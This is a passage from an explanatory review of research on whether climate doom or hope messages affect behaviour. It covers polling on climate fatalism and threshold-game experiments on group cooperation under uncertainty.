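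*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel and colleagues, 2026) tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. The journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data, so the results would be published even if they were disappointing. Six of the messages shifted several attitudes by between 1 and 4 percentage points, but none increased donations. Donating takes only a moment, which suggests that a shortage of time isn't the whole problem. The message about scientific consensus did the most to strengthen belief in climate change, but it reduced donations by about four points.

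In the earlier megastudy, a consensus message was also the only one that made liberals plant more trees. If similar messages can increase one demanding behaviour and reduce another, a single drop in tree planting is weak evidence that doom messages make people give up. More broadly, Voelkel's experiment suggests that short messages of any kind rarely get people to do something that costs them money.

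Capezzone, Conzo and colleagues (2026), in *We care, but delegate*, showed Italians a video about the natural disasters that climate change could bring to their country. The video made them more concerned, strengthened their belief that people ought to contribute, and led them to allocate more money to environmental causes. But it did not lead them to contribute more in a game where the outcome depended on what other players paid. Capezzone and colleagues think that participants held back in the game because they expected others to do the same. When they gave to environmental causes, they could be sure that their money would go where they sent it, whatever other people did.

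Experts did not predict these differences. When researchers asked academics and members of the public to forecast the megastudy's results in the United States, the academics did better on beliefs and policy support. Neither group could predict the effects on tree planting, and a forecast of no effect for every message would have been at least as accurate. This is a reason to be wary of confident claims from either side about how doom messages affect behaviour.

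### Imagining a bad future or a good one

A doom article describes what may happen to the world but leaves readers to work out how they are involved. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested exercises that help people work this out. Mann, who had called for combining urgency with agency, was one of the researchers. The team assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 exercises or to a control group that did none.

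Each exercise aimed mainly at one of three things:

- **Relevance.** For example, some people wrote comments on climate headlines, explaining why the news mattered to them or to people they knew.
- **Thinking about the future.** About 750 people imagined a bad future that followed from a failure to deal with climate change, and about 750 imagined a good one that followed from action. Half of each group pictured themselves in it and half a fictional character. Others planned how to carry out a climate goal or wrote a letter to a child.
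- **Response efficacy.** People learned how much various actions reduce emissions, or received feedback on their own carbon footprint.

Sinclair and colleagues predicted that relevance would most increase sharing, thinking about the future would most increase intentions to act, and response efficacy would most increase people's ratings of how much good an action does. The results broadly supported the first two predictions. People most wanted to share the news after writing about why it mattered. The exercises that most increased intentions to act had people imagine the future and connect it with themselves or someone close to them. On the Annenberg Public Policy Center's website, the researchers recommend "illustrating future scenarios", advice that covers both bad and good futures.

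This suggests why a doom text might spread widely without changing behaviour much. It gives people something to talk about, but it does not prompt them to imagine their own street in 2050 or what they would have to do this year to change that future. The explanation is tentative because the most successful exercises combined several elements, and nobody knows for certain which of them made the exercises effective.

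The measure of response efficacy also left out the most common doubt about climate action, that too few other people will act. Participants rated how much an action would help if many people took it. Someone who expects hardly anyone to give up flying could give that action the top rating and still see no point in taking it herself.

Sinclair and colleagues say that their best exercises increased sharing and "action", by which they mean intentions to act, without the backfire effects of the earlier megastudy. The letter to a child appeared in both experiments, and in the megastudy it increased policy support more than any other exercise but reduced the number of trees. An experiment without a tedious task at the end could not have detected that reduction. Sinclair's participants were also a receptive audience because, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Many people believe climate change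 is happening but most don't act* (2025), all of them already accepted that humans are changing the climate.

Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, studied advocacy rather than private habits, testing how 17 messages affected Americans' willingness to speak up, put pressure on politicians and give money. The most consistently effective message combined evidence that people can succeed by acting together and an appeal to the emotional rewards of taking part. Critics of pure alarm such as Mann would have expected this result, but it does not show that alarm itself does harm.

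### Dire messages and the belief in a just world

In Feinberg and Willer's experiment with Berkeley students, a disastrous ending made firm believers in a fair world more sceptical about global warming, but those students may have differed from their classmates in other ways that could explain the result. In a second experiment, Feinberg and Willer therefore tried to change the belief itself. They had 45 volunteers unscramble sentences implying either that the world is fair or that it is not, then showed them a video in which global warming threatened children. Those who had unscrambled the "fair" sentences became more sceptical and were less willing to reduce their carbon footprint. Feinberg told the Association for Psychological Science that "the scarier the message", the more such people "are motivated to deny it".

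The design is clever, but with only about 22 people per group, an effect size below about 0.6 would not have stood out from chance. Few messages in the later, larger experiments had effects close to that size. Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* that, a decade later, psychologists still disagreed about whether dire messages and solutions interact in the way Feinberg and Willer proposed.

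The megastudy provides an indirect test of Feinberg and Willer's theory. Conservatives tend to believe more strongly than liberals that people get what they deserve, so if the theory is right, a doom text should have made them doubt climate change. Their belief did not reliably change, even with thousands of them in the comparison, but their support for policy fell. People may find it easier to reject an unwelcome policy than to deny the danger. The test is loose, because liberals and conservatives differ in much else besides their views on justice.

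Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, also found little sign that stronger language leads to denial. They told some of their 10,527 participants that scientists agree humans are changing the climate, and told others that scientists also agree it is a crisis. The first message substantially corrected people's estimates of how many scientists agree (effect size 0.47) and slightly strengthened their belief in climate change. Adding the crisis statement did not make the message more or less effective.

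### Can good news make people complacent?

If messages of doom do little to increase effort, campaigners could try hope instead. In 2014 global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years, which gave campaigners good news to share. *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) examined how this news affected people.

In a survey of 574 people, distress about climate change was closely linked to motivation to act, while hope was not. The researchers then had people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about carbon emissions. The optimistic message made climate change seem less of a risk than the pessimistic one did. People who saw less risk felt less distress, and so had less motivation to act. The optimistic message did not strengthen people's belief that action would work, although advocates of hopeful messages had expected it to.

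This is a problem for the argument that news of other people's emissions cuts should encourage a woman to install a heat pump. She can also infer from the same news that less harm will follow if she does nothing, and Hornsey and Fielding's participants seem to have responded mainly to that.

Stories about how people succeeded may work better than news that a trend has improved. One message in the megastudy told people there was still time to act and gave examples of what collective action had achieved. Countries had agreed to protect the ozone layer, and protests in the American Midwest had pushed governors into building a network of charging stations. This message increased both belief and policy support among liberals and conservatives, whereas the doom text did not increase both in either group. The message about collective action describes success as something people brought about, so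 it gives readers less reason to think the problem will solve itself.

The hopeful message did not make people work harder, however. Liberals planted about as many trees after reading it as they would have otherwise, and conservatives planted fewer. Conservatives also planted fewer trees after most of the other messages, eight of the eleven in all, so hope was probably not the cause.

*Fear emotion reduces reported mitigation behavior in adolescents* compared a plain climate lecture with lectures that came with a video clip chosen to arouse either hope or fear. Students who had only the lecture learned more about climate change and reported doing more about it. Those who also saw the frightening clip reported doing less than the lecture-only group, and the difference was mostly in actions to cut emissions. The hopeful clip had no significant effect on reported behaviour, but students who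 saw it learned less.

That is some of the best evidence for the critics of alarm, because it concerns what people said they had done and not just how they felt. But teenagers rarely choose the family's heating or car, and they may misreport what they do. The hopeful clip also did little better than the fearful one, and neither worked better than a teacher explaining the subject.

The evidence on fear and hope conflicts less than it first appears to. Hornsey and Fielding measured motivation just after people had read about emissions, when a sense of danger is likely to matter most. Later behaviour depends on whether people know of anything worth doing, and they don't learn that from a frightening clip or a cheerful statistic.

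### One reading, measured at once

In most of these experiments people read or watched one thing and answered questions within minutes. Outside the laboratory, someone who follows the news may come across doom several times a week for years. To see why this matters, suppose that one article reduces a reader's effort by 2%. If the effect wears off before the next article arrives, she never does more than 2% less. If it lasts and builds up, then after 50 articles her effort is

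0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

of what it was at the start. An experiment with a single article would give the same result in both cases. It might also go the other way, if people get used to bad news and stop reacting to it. The learned-helplessness argument is about repeated experience, so the megastudy's small drop in tree planting neither confirms it nor refutes it.

The megastudy's participants also differed from a typical audience. About 81% came through online survey platforms, where people often get paid for dull tasks, which may be one reason so many finished all eight pages of numbers. Participants' average belief in climate change was already 85.7 out of 100, which left little room for messages to raise it.

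None of the experiments described here tracked whether people who read frightening messages turned down their heating that winter. Researchers could fill much of this gap by sending people different news every week for several months and then checking their electricity meters, bank transfers or attendance at meetings. Sinclair told Anthropocene Magazine that her team is now trying to measure everyday behaviour as well as intentions.

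## Who thinks it is too late, and whether they do less

Experimenters give people a frightening message and look for signs that they give up. Pollsters can instead find people who already think it is too late and ask what they do about the climate. The number of such people a poll finds depends a great deal on the wording of the question.

### How the question changes the answer

Ipsos' *People and Climate Change* (2026) reports a poll of 23,704 people in 31 countries from January and February 2026. YouGov polled 1,126 American adults in December 2025. Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities surveyed 1,146 Americans in November 2025 for *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026). Ross's *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?* describes a survey of 1,431 Canadians from the late summer of 2025. Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries in 2021.

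| Survey | Statement or question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 31 countries | "Climate change is beyond our control – it's too late to do anything about it" | 25% agree, 48% disagree (US: 21% agree; Canada: 17%) |
| Ross, Canada | Whether they are "climate doomers", who believe that climate action no longer matters | 11–12% say they are |
| YouGov, US | Which view is closest to their own, with one option being that it is "already too late to avoid the worst effects" | 9% choose that option |
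| Yale and George Mason, US | How strongly they feel "hopeless" about global warming | 40% very or moderately |
| Hickman and colleagues, ten countries | Whether climate change makes them think that "humanity is doomed" | 56% yes |

The Ipsos statement, that it is too late to do anything, is stronger than the YouGov option, that it is too late to avoid the worst effects. Someone who chooses the YouGov option may still see plenty worth doing. Fewer Americans should therefore accept the Ipsos statement, but more than twice as many did.

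One likely reason is the phrase "beyond our control". Doomists agree with it, but so do people who think that climate change is natural and that humans never controlled it. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 29% of Americans thought global warming was mostly natural. The question format also matters. YouGov offered several views to choose from, whereas people with no firm opinion often agree with a statement when it is the only one they are given. This tendency is stronger in some countries than in others, and may partly explain the highest figure in the Ipsos poll, 62% in India. India and Japan were the only countries where more people agreed than disagreed.

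Feeling hopeless is also different from believing that nothing can be done. The share of Americans who felt hopeless rose by six percentage points between spring and autumn 2025, but only 9% told YouGov a month later that it was too late to avoid the worst. In a Canadian federal survey covered by the Western Standard, 37% felt hopeless about climate change, about three times the share of Canadians who call themselves doomers.

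People can think human extinction is likely without being doomists. A quarter of YouGov's respondents thought climate change was likely to wipe out the human race, but only 9% thought it was too late to avoid the worst effects. At least 16% therefore considered extinction likely without choosing the "too late" option.

The word "doomed" has the same ambiguity. blogTO's *Nearly half of young Canadians think humanity is totally doomed* (2023) reports that 48% of 1,000 Canadians aged 16 to 25 said humanity is doomed and 73% found the future frightening. Some may have meant that people will fail to act, others that acting would no longer help, and others may just have wanted to say how bad they felt, so neither youth survey shows how many were fatalists.

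### Why people think others have given up

Canadians greatly overestimate how many doomers there are. When Ross asked them to guess, the average answer was 42%, while the true figure was 11 or 12%. This mistake could itself do harm, because someone who believes that two in five of their neighbours have given up has less reason to expect that enough people will cut their emissions, even if they aren't a doomer themselves.

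But part of the error probably comes from how people guess percentages and has little to do with doom. When people are unsure, they tend to guess towards the middle, so they overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones. Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* describes work by Tiede and colleagues (2026) in which people made this mistake about each other's habits, overestimating uncommon choices and underestimating common ones. According to the headline, telling people the true figures may not get them to do more.

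Doomers may also be unusually visible, because they are more common among heavy users of social media. Up to 37% of Canadians who use the social network Bluesky call themselves doomers, but that figure probably comes from a small number of respondents, and it doesn't show whether Bluesky makes people despair or attracts people who already despair.

### "Governments will not do enough"

Pessimism about governments is far more common than doomism. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,524 Americans from March 2026. About six in ten said the world's countries will not "collectively do enough to avoid the worst impacts from climate change", while a quarter said they will. Among Democrats and those who lean Democratic, the share who said they will not rose from 51% in 2022 to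 69% in 2026.

The question is about what governments will do, not what they still could do, so pessimistic answers don't necessarily show fatalism. Democrats also had good reason to revise their forecast, since the Trump administration had withdrawn from international climate agreements and weakened limits on emissions from cars and power plants.

Nor did they stop wanting action. In the same survey, 92% of Democrats supported American participation in international efforts on climate change. If 69% expect those efforts to fall short, the share who hold both views must be at least

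69% + 92% − 100% = 61%

Most Democrats therefore support a policy they expect to be insufficient. That is reasonable, because a policy that misses its target can still prevent much harm.

Swissinfo's *Climate fatalism and disengagement in Switzerland are on the rise* (2026) reports that 29% of Swiss respondents in the Ipsos poll thought it was too late to do anything about climate change, and 32% thought their government had a clear plan for dealing with it. Both shares were higher than in France, Italy or Germany. Marcus Burke, an analyst at Ipsos, suggests that this combination reduces people's sense of urgency. But the two groups may not overlap at all. Ipsos also questioned only 500 people in Switzerland, so the three-point difference from France could easily be due to chance.

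The Down2Earth research project has surveyed the German public during UN climate summits since 2015. In November 2025, nearly 60% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that any action is futile as long as others do not act, according to Climate Matters' *Results from Down2Earth survey*. This fatalism would disappear if people saw others acting.

### David Suzuki's "it's too late"

David Suzuki, a scientist and broadcaster, is probably Canada's best-known environmentalist. In an old interview on The Canadian Encyclopedia's *David Suzuki interview* page, he said that if Nelson Mandela could keep hoping through all his years in jail, "nobody's got the right to say it's too late". In July 2025 he told iPolitics, "I've never said this before to the media, but it's too late" (Legree, 2025, *'It's too late'*).

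Suzuki based this on the nine planetary boundaries, a framework that the Swedish scientist Johan Rockström and others developed to estimate how far people can safely alter systems such as the climate and the ozone layer. In a later interview with the Canadian Press, covered by the Western Standard, he spoke of "tipping points, they're called planetary boundaries", but the two are different. Scientists set the boundaries cautiously, and crossing one raises the risk of lasting damage but doesn't show that a system has tipped. The ozone layer has been recovering since countries stopped making the chemicals that damaged it.

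Suzuki still wanted people to keep trying. Within days, *No, David Suzuki hasn't given up on the climate fight* (Stringer-Holden, 2025) reported that he now wanted environmentalists to concentrate on their communities instead of trying to force change through law, politics and economics. In a column, Suzuki and Hanington (2025) wrote that it may be too late for gradual change and is certainly too late to stop the world from getting warmer, "but solutions are here". He meant that some warming was unavoidable and that a political strategy had failed, but readers could just as easily take the headline, "It's too late", to mean that nothing anyone does matters.

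About two months after the headline appeared, 18% of Canadians in Ross's survey remembered it, and just over half of those, or roughly one Canadian in ten, had talked about it with people around them. The most common reactions were frustration, helplessness and anxiety. Greenpeace's *From frustration to action* describes a more mixed response, in which some people were relieved to hear someone of Suzuki's standing say plainly that the current approach wasn't working, while others risked sinking into hopelessness.

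We cannot tell whether the headline turned anyone into a doomer, because nobody had asked the same people before the interview. When Ross surveyed them, 18% remembered the headline and at most 12% were doomers, so at least a third of those who remembered it were not doomers. The survey did not settle whether doom affects what people do, and Ross calls for research into that question.

### Do fatalists do less?

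The largest study of this question, *Unstoppable climate change?* (Mayer and Smith, 2019), combined two international surveys covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who saw climate change as dangerous were more likely to have changed their behaviour and more willing to pay to address it, while those who believed it was unstoppable were less likely to have changed their behaviour and less willing to pay. Mayer and Smith measured only whether people had acted at all, because a list of particular actions, such as installing solar panels, would have made people in poorer countries look inactive when they may care a great deal but be unable to afford them.

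They also found that fatalism changed the link between seeing the danger and acting on it, as Witte's model predicts. But "unstoppable" has the same problem as "beyond our control". Someone who has never despaired over a tipping point could still call climate change unstoppable, and see no reason to pay a carbon tax, because they think the sun is warming the planet.

Jennifer Marlon and colleagues (2019) partly avoided this problem by separating different kinds of hope and doubt. In 2013 they asked Americans who accepted that the world was warming what made them hopeful or doubtful that people could reduce it. The most common answer to the question about hope, given by 17%, was that nothing made them hopeful. The researchers then used the answers to write statements for a second survey of 1,310 people. They also asked these people whether they supported climate policies and were willing to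 act, for example by signing petitions or contacting officials. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) quotes some of the statements.

| Kind of hope or doubt | Words from a typical statement | Political engagement and policy support |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | "humanity will rise to the occasion" | Higher |
| False hope | "nature will take care of it" | Lower |
| Constructive doubt | "most people are unwilling to take individual action" | Higher |
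| Fatalistic doubt | "you can't fight Mother Nature" | Lower |

The third row shows that people who doubted that others would act were more engaged than those who did not, which suggests that pessimism does not always discourage people. Many Democrats expressed a very similar doubt in the Pew survey, so the growth of that doubt need not mean that Democrats are giving up.

The fourth row covers fatalistic doubt, which Marlon and colleagues defined as the belief that the climate is in the hands of God or nature, so that people could never have done anything about it. Doomists believe that people could have prevented the damage but have left it too late, so the row doesn't confirm that doomism leads to inaction. Some people in the first survey did give "already too late" as a reason for doubt, but the result for fatalistic doubt doesn't show how politically active they were.

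Maria Ojala, a Swedish psychologist, found a similar division among 723 teenagers and 381 young adults in 2012. She distinguished constructive hope from hope based on denying that the problem is serious, according to the summary of her study in NAAEE's *Hope Is Important for Engaging Young People in Environmental Issues*. Young people with more constructive hope reported doing more for the environment, even after she allowed for their values, knowledge and gender and the influence of people around them. Those whose hope rested on denial reported doing less, but among the young adults, denial no longer predicted behaviour once she took the other factors into account.

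Ojala later asked high-school students about their teachers. Students with constructive hope tended to say their teachers took worries about society seriously and talked about solutions. Students whose hope rested on denial more often described their teachers as pessimistic and dismissive of their feelings. Gloomy teaching may push students into denial, as Witte would predict. But a student who already thinks climate change is exaggerated may find an ordinary lesson gloomy.

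### Worry usually goes with action

People who worry about climate change generally do more about it than people who don't. In 2022 Charles Ogunbode and colleagues published a survey of 12,246 people in 32 countries. People who were more anxious about climate change reported more environmentally friendly private behaviour in 24 of the countries, but more activism in only 12. They also reported worse mental health in almost every country.

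Politics may explain some of this. In the YouGov survey, 36% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans said concern about climate change distressed them. Fifty-eight percent of Democrats had reconsidered lifestyle choices such as diet and travel because of it, compared with 16% of Republicans. Pooling the two parties would produce a link between distress and reconsidering lifestyle choices even if distress had no effect within either party.

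Many researchers nevertheless believe that anxiety motivates people. *The relevance of behavioral patterns in dealing with human-induced climate change* (Grüner and Mußhoff, 2026) surveyed 1,510 researchers about which tendencies help or hinder the response to climate change. The respondents saw climate anxiety as one of the main drivers of action and avoidance of information as a considerable barrier. The survey recorded informed opinions and did not measure behaviour, and experts did no better than the public at predicting how climate messages would affect tree planting.

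### Scientists who trust technology

Optimists can also find reasons to do little. Dablander and colleagues (2026) surveyed 9,199 scientists in 115 countries for *Techno-optimistic scientists take fewer climate actions*. According to Ball (2026), in *"Tech Optimism" Vs. Realistic Hope*, just over a quarter of the scientists agreed that "Advances in technology will largely solve the problems caused by climate change", and 44% disagreed.

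Daily Baltic's *Tech-optimistic scientists are less likely to act on climate* (2026) reports that scientists who trusted technology were 23% less likely than more sceptical colleagues to take civic action, such as signing petitions or joining demonstrations, and 18% less likely to make large lifestyle changes, such as flying less. These are relative differences, so if 40 in every 100 sceptics had taken civic action, about 31 in every 100 optimists would have.

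Ball, a climate campaigner, dismisses the statement as "techno-magic" because it relies on advances that do not exist yet. But he dislikes the label "techno-optimism", since he thinks optimism about technology is justified as long as nobody expects technology to solve the problem by itself. A scientist who develops better batteries might well agree with the statement, and her main contribution to limiting climate change would not appear in a count of petitions. Faith in technology was more common among scientists on the political right and among those in the natural and applied sciences. Both groups may have other reasons for staying away from demonstrations.

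Still, complacency may be a larger problem than despair, because more people are complacent. In the YouGov survey, 9% of Americans thought the world could avoid the worst effects of climate change without doing anything, and another 17% thought that roughly the present steps would be enough. Together they make up 26%, almost three times the 9% who thought it was too late. Campaigners who soften every warning to avoid creating doomists could leave this much larger group with no reason to change its mind.

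### Does despair come before inaction?

Nobody randomly assigned the people in these surveys to be fatalistic or hopeful, so the surveys cannot show that fatalism made anyone do less. The problem is easiest to see with invented figures. Suppose a pollster questions 1,000 people and finds this:

| | Act on climate change | Do not act |
|---|---|---|
| Think it is too late | 30 | 70 |
| Think there is still time | 470 | 430 |

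Among the doomists, 30% act, compared with 52% of the others. Despair may have caused the difference. If so, 522 people would have been active before anyone became a doomist. Then 100 people, 52 of them active, would have decided it was too late, and 22 of those 52 would have stopped acting.

But the same table could arise without anyone changing what they do. Suppose 500 people were active and 500 were not from the start, and 30 of the active people and 70 of the inactive ones later decided it was too late. Inactive people might find the belief more attractive because it gives them an excuse. For example, someone who never wanted to give up flying may be glad to hear that doing so would make no difference.

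If despair came first, a campaign to convince the doomists that there is still time might bring 22 people back. If inaction came first, the same campaign might change 100 minds without changing anyone's behaviour, because people would find another excuse. Even if despair came first, it led only 22 active people out of 522, or about 4%, to stop. The loss would be more serious if those 22 were organisers whom others followed.

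Some evidence suggests that people adjust their beliefs to suit their behaviour. The University of Geneva's *Why We Overestimate the Positive Impact of Our Actions on the Climate* describes research by Mario Herberz and colleagues, who say that people tend to rate the actions they already take as more effective because this lets them think well of themselves. By the same reasoning, someone who takes no action has a motive to think that no action would work, and a scientist who flies to six conferences a year has a motive to believe in cleaner aircraft.

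Acting can also create hope. Marlon and colleagues describe interviews at a climate march in which some people said they had felt no hope until they arrived and saw how many others had come. Others were still not hopeful and marched out of a sense of duty. If researchers surveyed the first group after the march, they would find hopeful activists, but the hope would have come from marching and would not be the reason they went.

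Constructive doubt may arise in the same way. Someone who spends her Saturdays knocking on doors for a climate campaign may learn that most people are unwilling to do much, in which case her activism caused her doubt. If years of this convinced her that it was too late but she carried on out of habit, she would make doomists as a group look more active, and could hide harm that despair did to other people.

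The reverse explanation cannot account for everything. Salomon and colleagues found in experiments that people intended to save less energy after being told that individual action was useless, so doubt can come first. The surveys cannot show how much of the difference between fatalists and others arises this way.

### What it would take to find out

Researchers could learn more by questioning the same people repeatedly, in what they call a panel study. Let F be how fatalistic someone is and A how much she does about the climate, with a small 1 or 2 for the first or second interview. A simple version of the analysis estimates two equations at once:

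A₂ = a × A₁ + b × F₁

F₂ = c × F₁ + d × A₁

The first equation compares people who were equally active at the start. If b is negative, the more fatalistic ones did less later, as critics of alarm would expect. If d is negative, inactive people became more fatalistic later, as one would expect if fatalism serves as an excuse. Both could be true. Even a panel leaves some doubt, since losing a job could first make someone gloomy and then leave her unable to afford a heat pump.

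Taciano Milfont (2012) surveyed the same New Zealanders three times over one year. People who knew more about climate change were more concerned about it, and greater concern seemed to lead to more confidence that they could personally help. That counts against the idea that worrying about the climate makes people feel powerless. However, Milfont did not track what participants did, and a year may be too short for despair to build up.

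No panel study of doomism and behaviour seems to have appeared since, although some of the data for one may exist. The Privy Council Office's *Surveying Canadians' Climate Change Beliefs, Attitudes and Behaviours Over Time* (2023) describes a programme in which the Canadian government surveyed the same people several times between 2021 and 2023. Ojala, now at Örebro University, has a grant to follow young people's worry about climate change from 2022 to 2026.

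For now, the nearest substitute is the German series. Between 2023 and 2025, according to Climate Matters, Germans became less confident that climate action could work, and fewer of them supported climate policy. Their climate-friendly behaviour stayed about the same, and almost half still said they limited or changed how they travelled. If losing confidence quickly made people stop, this behaviour should have declined too. But these are averages for the whole population, so some people may have given up while others started. People may also have kept many of the habits because they were cheap or convenient. A man who cycles to work because parking is expensive will probably keep cycling even if he decides it is too late.

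## Whether a known threshold helps groups cooperate

Many Germans in the Down2Earth survey thought climate action was futile as long as others did not act. Economists can study that doubt by having small groups play for real money, with each player's earnings depending on what the others pay. In a threshold game, everyone loses money unless the group pays in a certain amount. Researchers can watch what players do as the loss gets closer, instead of asking what they would do.

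Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026), in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, put 750 people in Britain into groups of five to play such a game online. The rules were:

1. Each player starts with 40 tokens, worth £0.50 each.
2. In each of ten rounds, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 tokens into a common account, then sees what the others paid.
3. If the account reaches the threshold by the end, players keep the tokens they have left. If it falls short, they lose 90% of them. Nobody gets any payments back.
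4. Before the first and sixth rounds, players propose a total for the group and pledge an amount of their own. They are free to break these pledges.

The instructions spoke only of preventing "damage" and did not mention the climate, so players' opinions about climate change should have mattered little.

### Why people pay when they know the threshold

Suppose the threshold is exactly 100 tokens and each player pays 20 and keeps 20. A player who pays only 18 brings the total down to 98, loses 90% of her remaining 22 tokens, and ends up with 2.2. If she pays 22, she keeps 18. She therefore does best by paying 20, as long as the others do. Economists call an outcome a Nash equilibrium when nobody can gain by changing only their own choice.

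In another equilibrium, nobody contributes and everyone keeps 4 tokens. A single player cannot improve on that, because even her whole 40 tokens would not reach the threshold. When the threshold is known, players therefore need to trust one another enough to expect the better outcome, but they don't need to be generous. In the experiment, all 25 groups with a threshold of 100 reached it.

When the threshold was 150, only 64% of groups reached it, although they too knew exactly what they had to pay. Hurlstone and colleagues think this is the first experimental evidence that knowing the threshold may not be enough to make groups cooperate when the threshold is high. A likely reason is that one uncooperative player does more damage at a higher threshold. If one person refuses to pay towards a threshold of 100, the other four can pay 25 each and still keep 15. With a threshold of 150, they would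 have to pay 37.5 each and would keep 2.5, which is less than the 4 tokens they would have if nobody paid.

### How uncertainty weakens the incentive

Now suppose the threshold may be any number from 50 to 150, and the computer draws it only after the last round. If the group has paid Q tokens, the chance that this is enough is

P(safe) = (Q − 50) / 100

A player who has paid q tokens expects to end up with

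(40 − q) × [0.1 + 0.9 × P(safe)]

If all five pay 20, the total is 100 and the chance of safety is 50%. Each token a player has left is then worth 0.55 tokens on average, because she has an even chance of keeping all of it or a tenth of it. Paying one more token therefore costs her 0.55. It also raises the chance of safety by one percentage point, which saves her

0.01 × 0.9 × 20 = 0.18 tokens

An extra token costs a player 0.55 and saves her only 0.18, so she would do better to pay less than 20. But it also saves the other four players 0.18 each, which brings the group's total gain to 0.90.

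Self-interest pulls the group's total down to about 66, while a group that wanted to maximise its joint earnings would pay about 119.

| Group total | Chance of avoiding the loss | Average tokens each player ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| 66 (self-interest) | 16% | 6.5 |
| 100 | 50% | 11.0 |
| 119 (best for the group) | 69% | 11.7 |

The average threshold is 100 in both versions of the game, so uncertainty does not bring the danger closer on average. Holding back two tokens causes the loss when the threshold is known, but only makes it slightly more likely when the threshold is uncertain.

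### How precisely people need to know the threshold

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg showed in 2012 that whether groups cooperate depends on what they are uncertain about. *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance* (Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reports that eight of ten groups avoided catastrophe when they knew both the threshold and the size of the loss. All ten did when only the size of the loss was uncertain, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain.

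Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then worked out how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. Each group had ten players, and each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten at €1. The €0.10 chips stood for cheap ways of cutting emissions, and the €1 chips for expensive ones such as removing carbon dioxide from the air. Each chip earned every player €0.05, no matter who bought it. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15.

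An expensive chip thus costs its buyer €0.95 after she gets five cents back. If the threshold may lie anywhere in a range w chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/w. It is worth buying if

15 / w ≥ 0.95, so w ≤ 15.8

Barrett and Dannenberg therefore predicted that groups would cooperate only if the range was narrower than about 16 chips. They tested this with 500 students, always keeping the average threshold at 150.

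| Threshold | Width of range | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Players who paid at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | None for certain; one had a 7% chance | 18% |

Players cooperated much less in the third row than in the second, as predicted, although the range was only ten chips wider. Their pledges were also less reliable. In a questionnaire afterwards, most players with a narrow range said they had pledged what they meant to pay, while most with a wide range said they had used their pledges mainly to get others to pay.

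The result for the range of 145–155 is harder to interpret. In their 2016 review, Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues read the drop from eight groups to four as a sign that even slight uncertainty is a major obstacle. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that the difference could be due to chance, and that these groups bought slightly more chips on average than groups who knew the threshold. Ten groups per version are too few to show which interpretation is right.

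The limit of 15.8 chips also depends on the stakes. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the same formula would put the limit at 158 chips, and all the ranges in the table would be narrow enough. The range for Greenland's threshold, from 0.8 to 3.0 °C, has a width about one and a half times its central estimate, while the widest range that worked in the experiment was a fifteenth of its average. Whether the uncertainty about Greenland is too great for governments to cooperate depends on how their losses compare with the cost of the last and most expensive emissions cuts, which nobody has estimated. Barrett and Dannenberg call for research on such estimates.

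### An uncertain threshold is still better than none

If an uncertain threshold gives self-interested players no reason to pay, they should pay no more than they would under gradual damage. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* by adding a version with no threshold, in which players earned five cents for every chip but could not lose the €15.

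| Version | Average number of chips per group |
|---|---|
| No threshold | 49 |
| Threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 | 77 |
| Threshold of exactly 150 | 151 |

The theory predicted that players would buy no chips in the first two versions. They bought some in both, partly because the cheap chips cost so little, but an uncertain threshold led them to buy over 50% more than no threshold did. A quarter of players with an uncertain threshold bought at least some expensive chips.

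Both sides of the argument about tipping-point warnings can use this result. Lenton and others who wanted to replace the picture of climate change as a smooth process can say that the prospect of a threshold makes people do more, even if nobody knows where it is. Critics such as Kopp can reply that groups bought 77 chips when even the lowest possible threshold was 100, so their extra effort reduced the gradual damage but did nothing to prevent the catastrophe.

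However, the experiment did not compare two ways of describing the same danger. Players with no threshold had less to lose, so it was reasonable for them to pay less. A test of warnings would keep the stakes the same for every group and tell only some groups about the threshold.

### Warnings that arrive halfway through

Some climate scientists hope to detect an approaching tipping point through early-warning signals, such as a system recovering more and more slowly from small disturbances. If such a signal narrowed the range of possible thresholds enough, governments might start to cooperate as players do when they know the threshold. But the signal would come after years of negotiating under uncertainty, when governments might no longer trust one another.

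In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this with 240 people in Australia, in groups of six. Most groups began with a threshold that could be anywhere from $0 to $240. After five of the ten rounds, some unexpectedly learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. The vaguer warning had no effect. The more precise one raised payments to about the level of groups that had known the threshold from the start. It also more than doubled the share of groups that avoided the loss, but with only ten groups per version, that increase could be due to chance.

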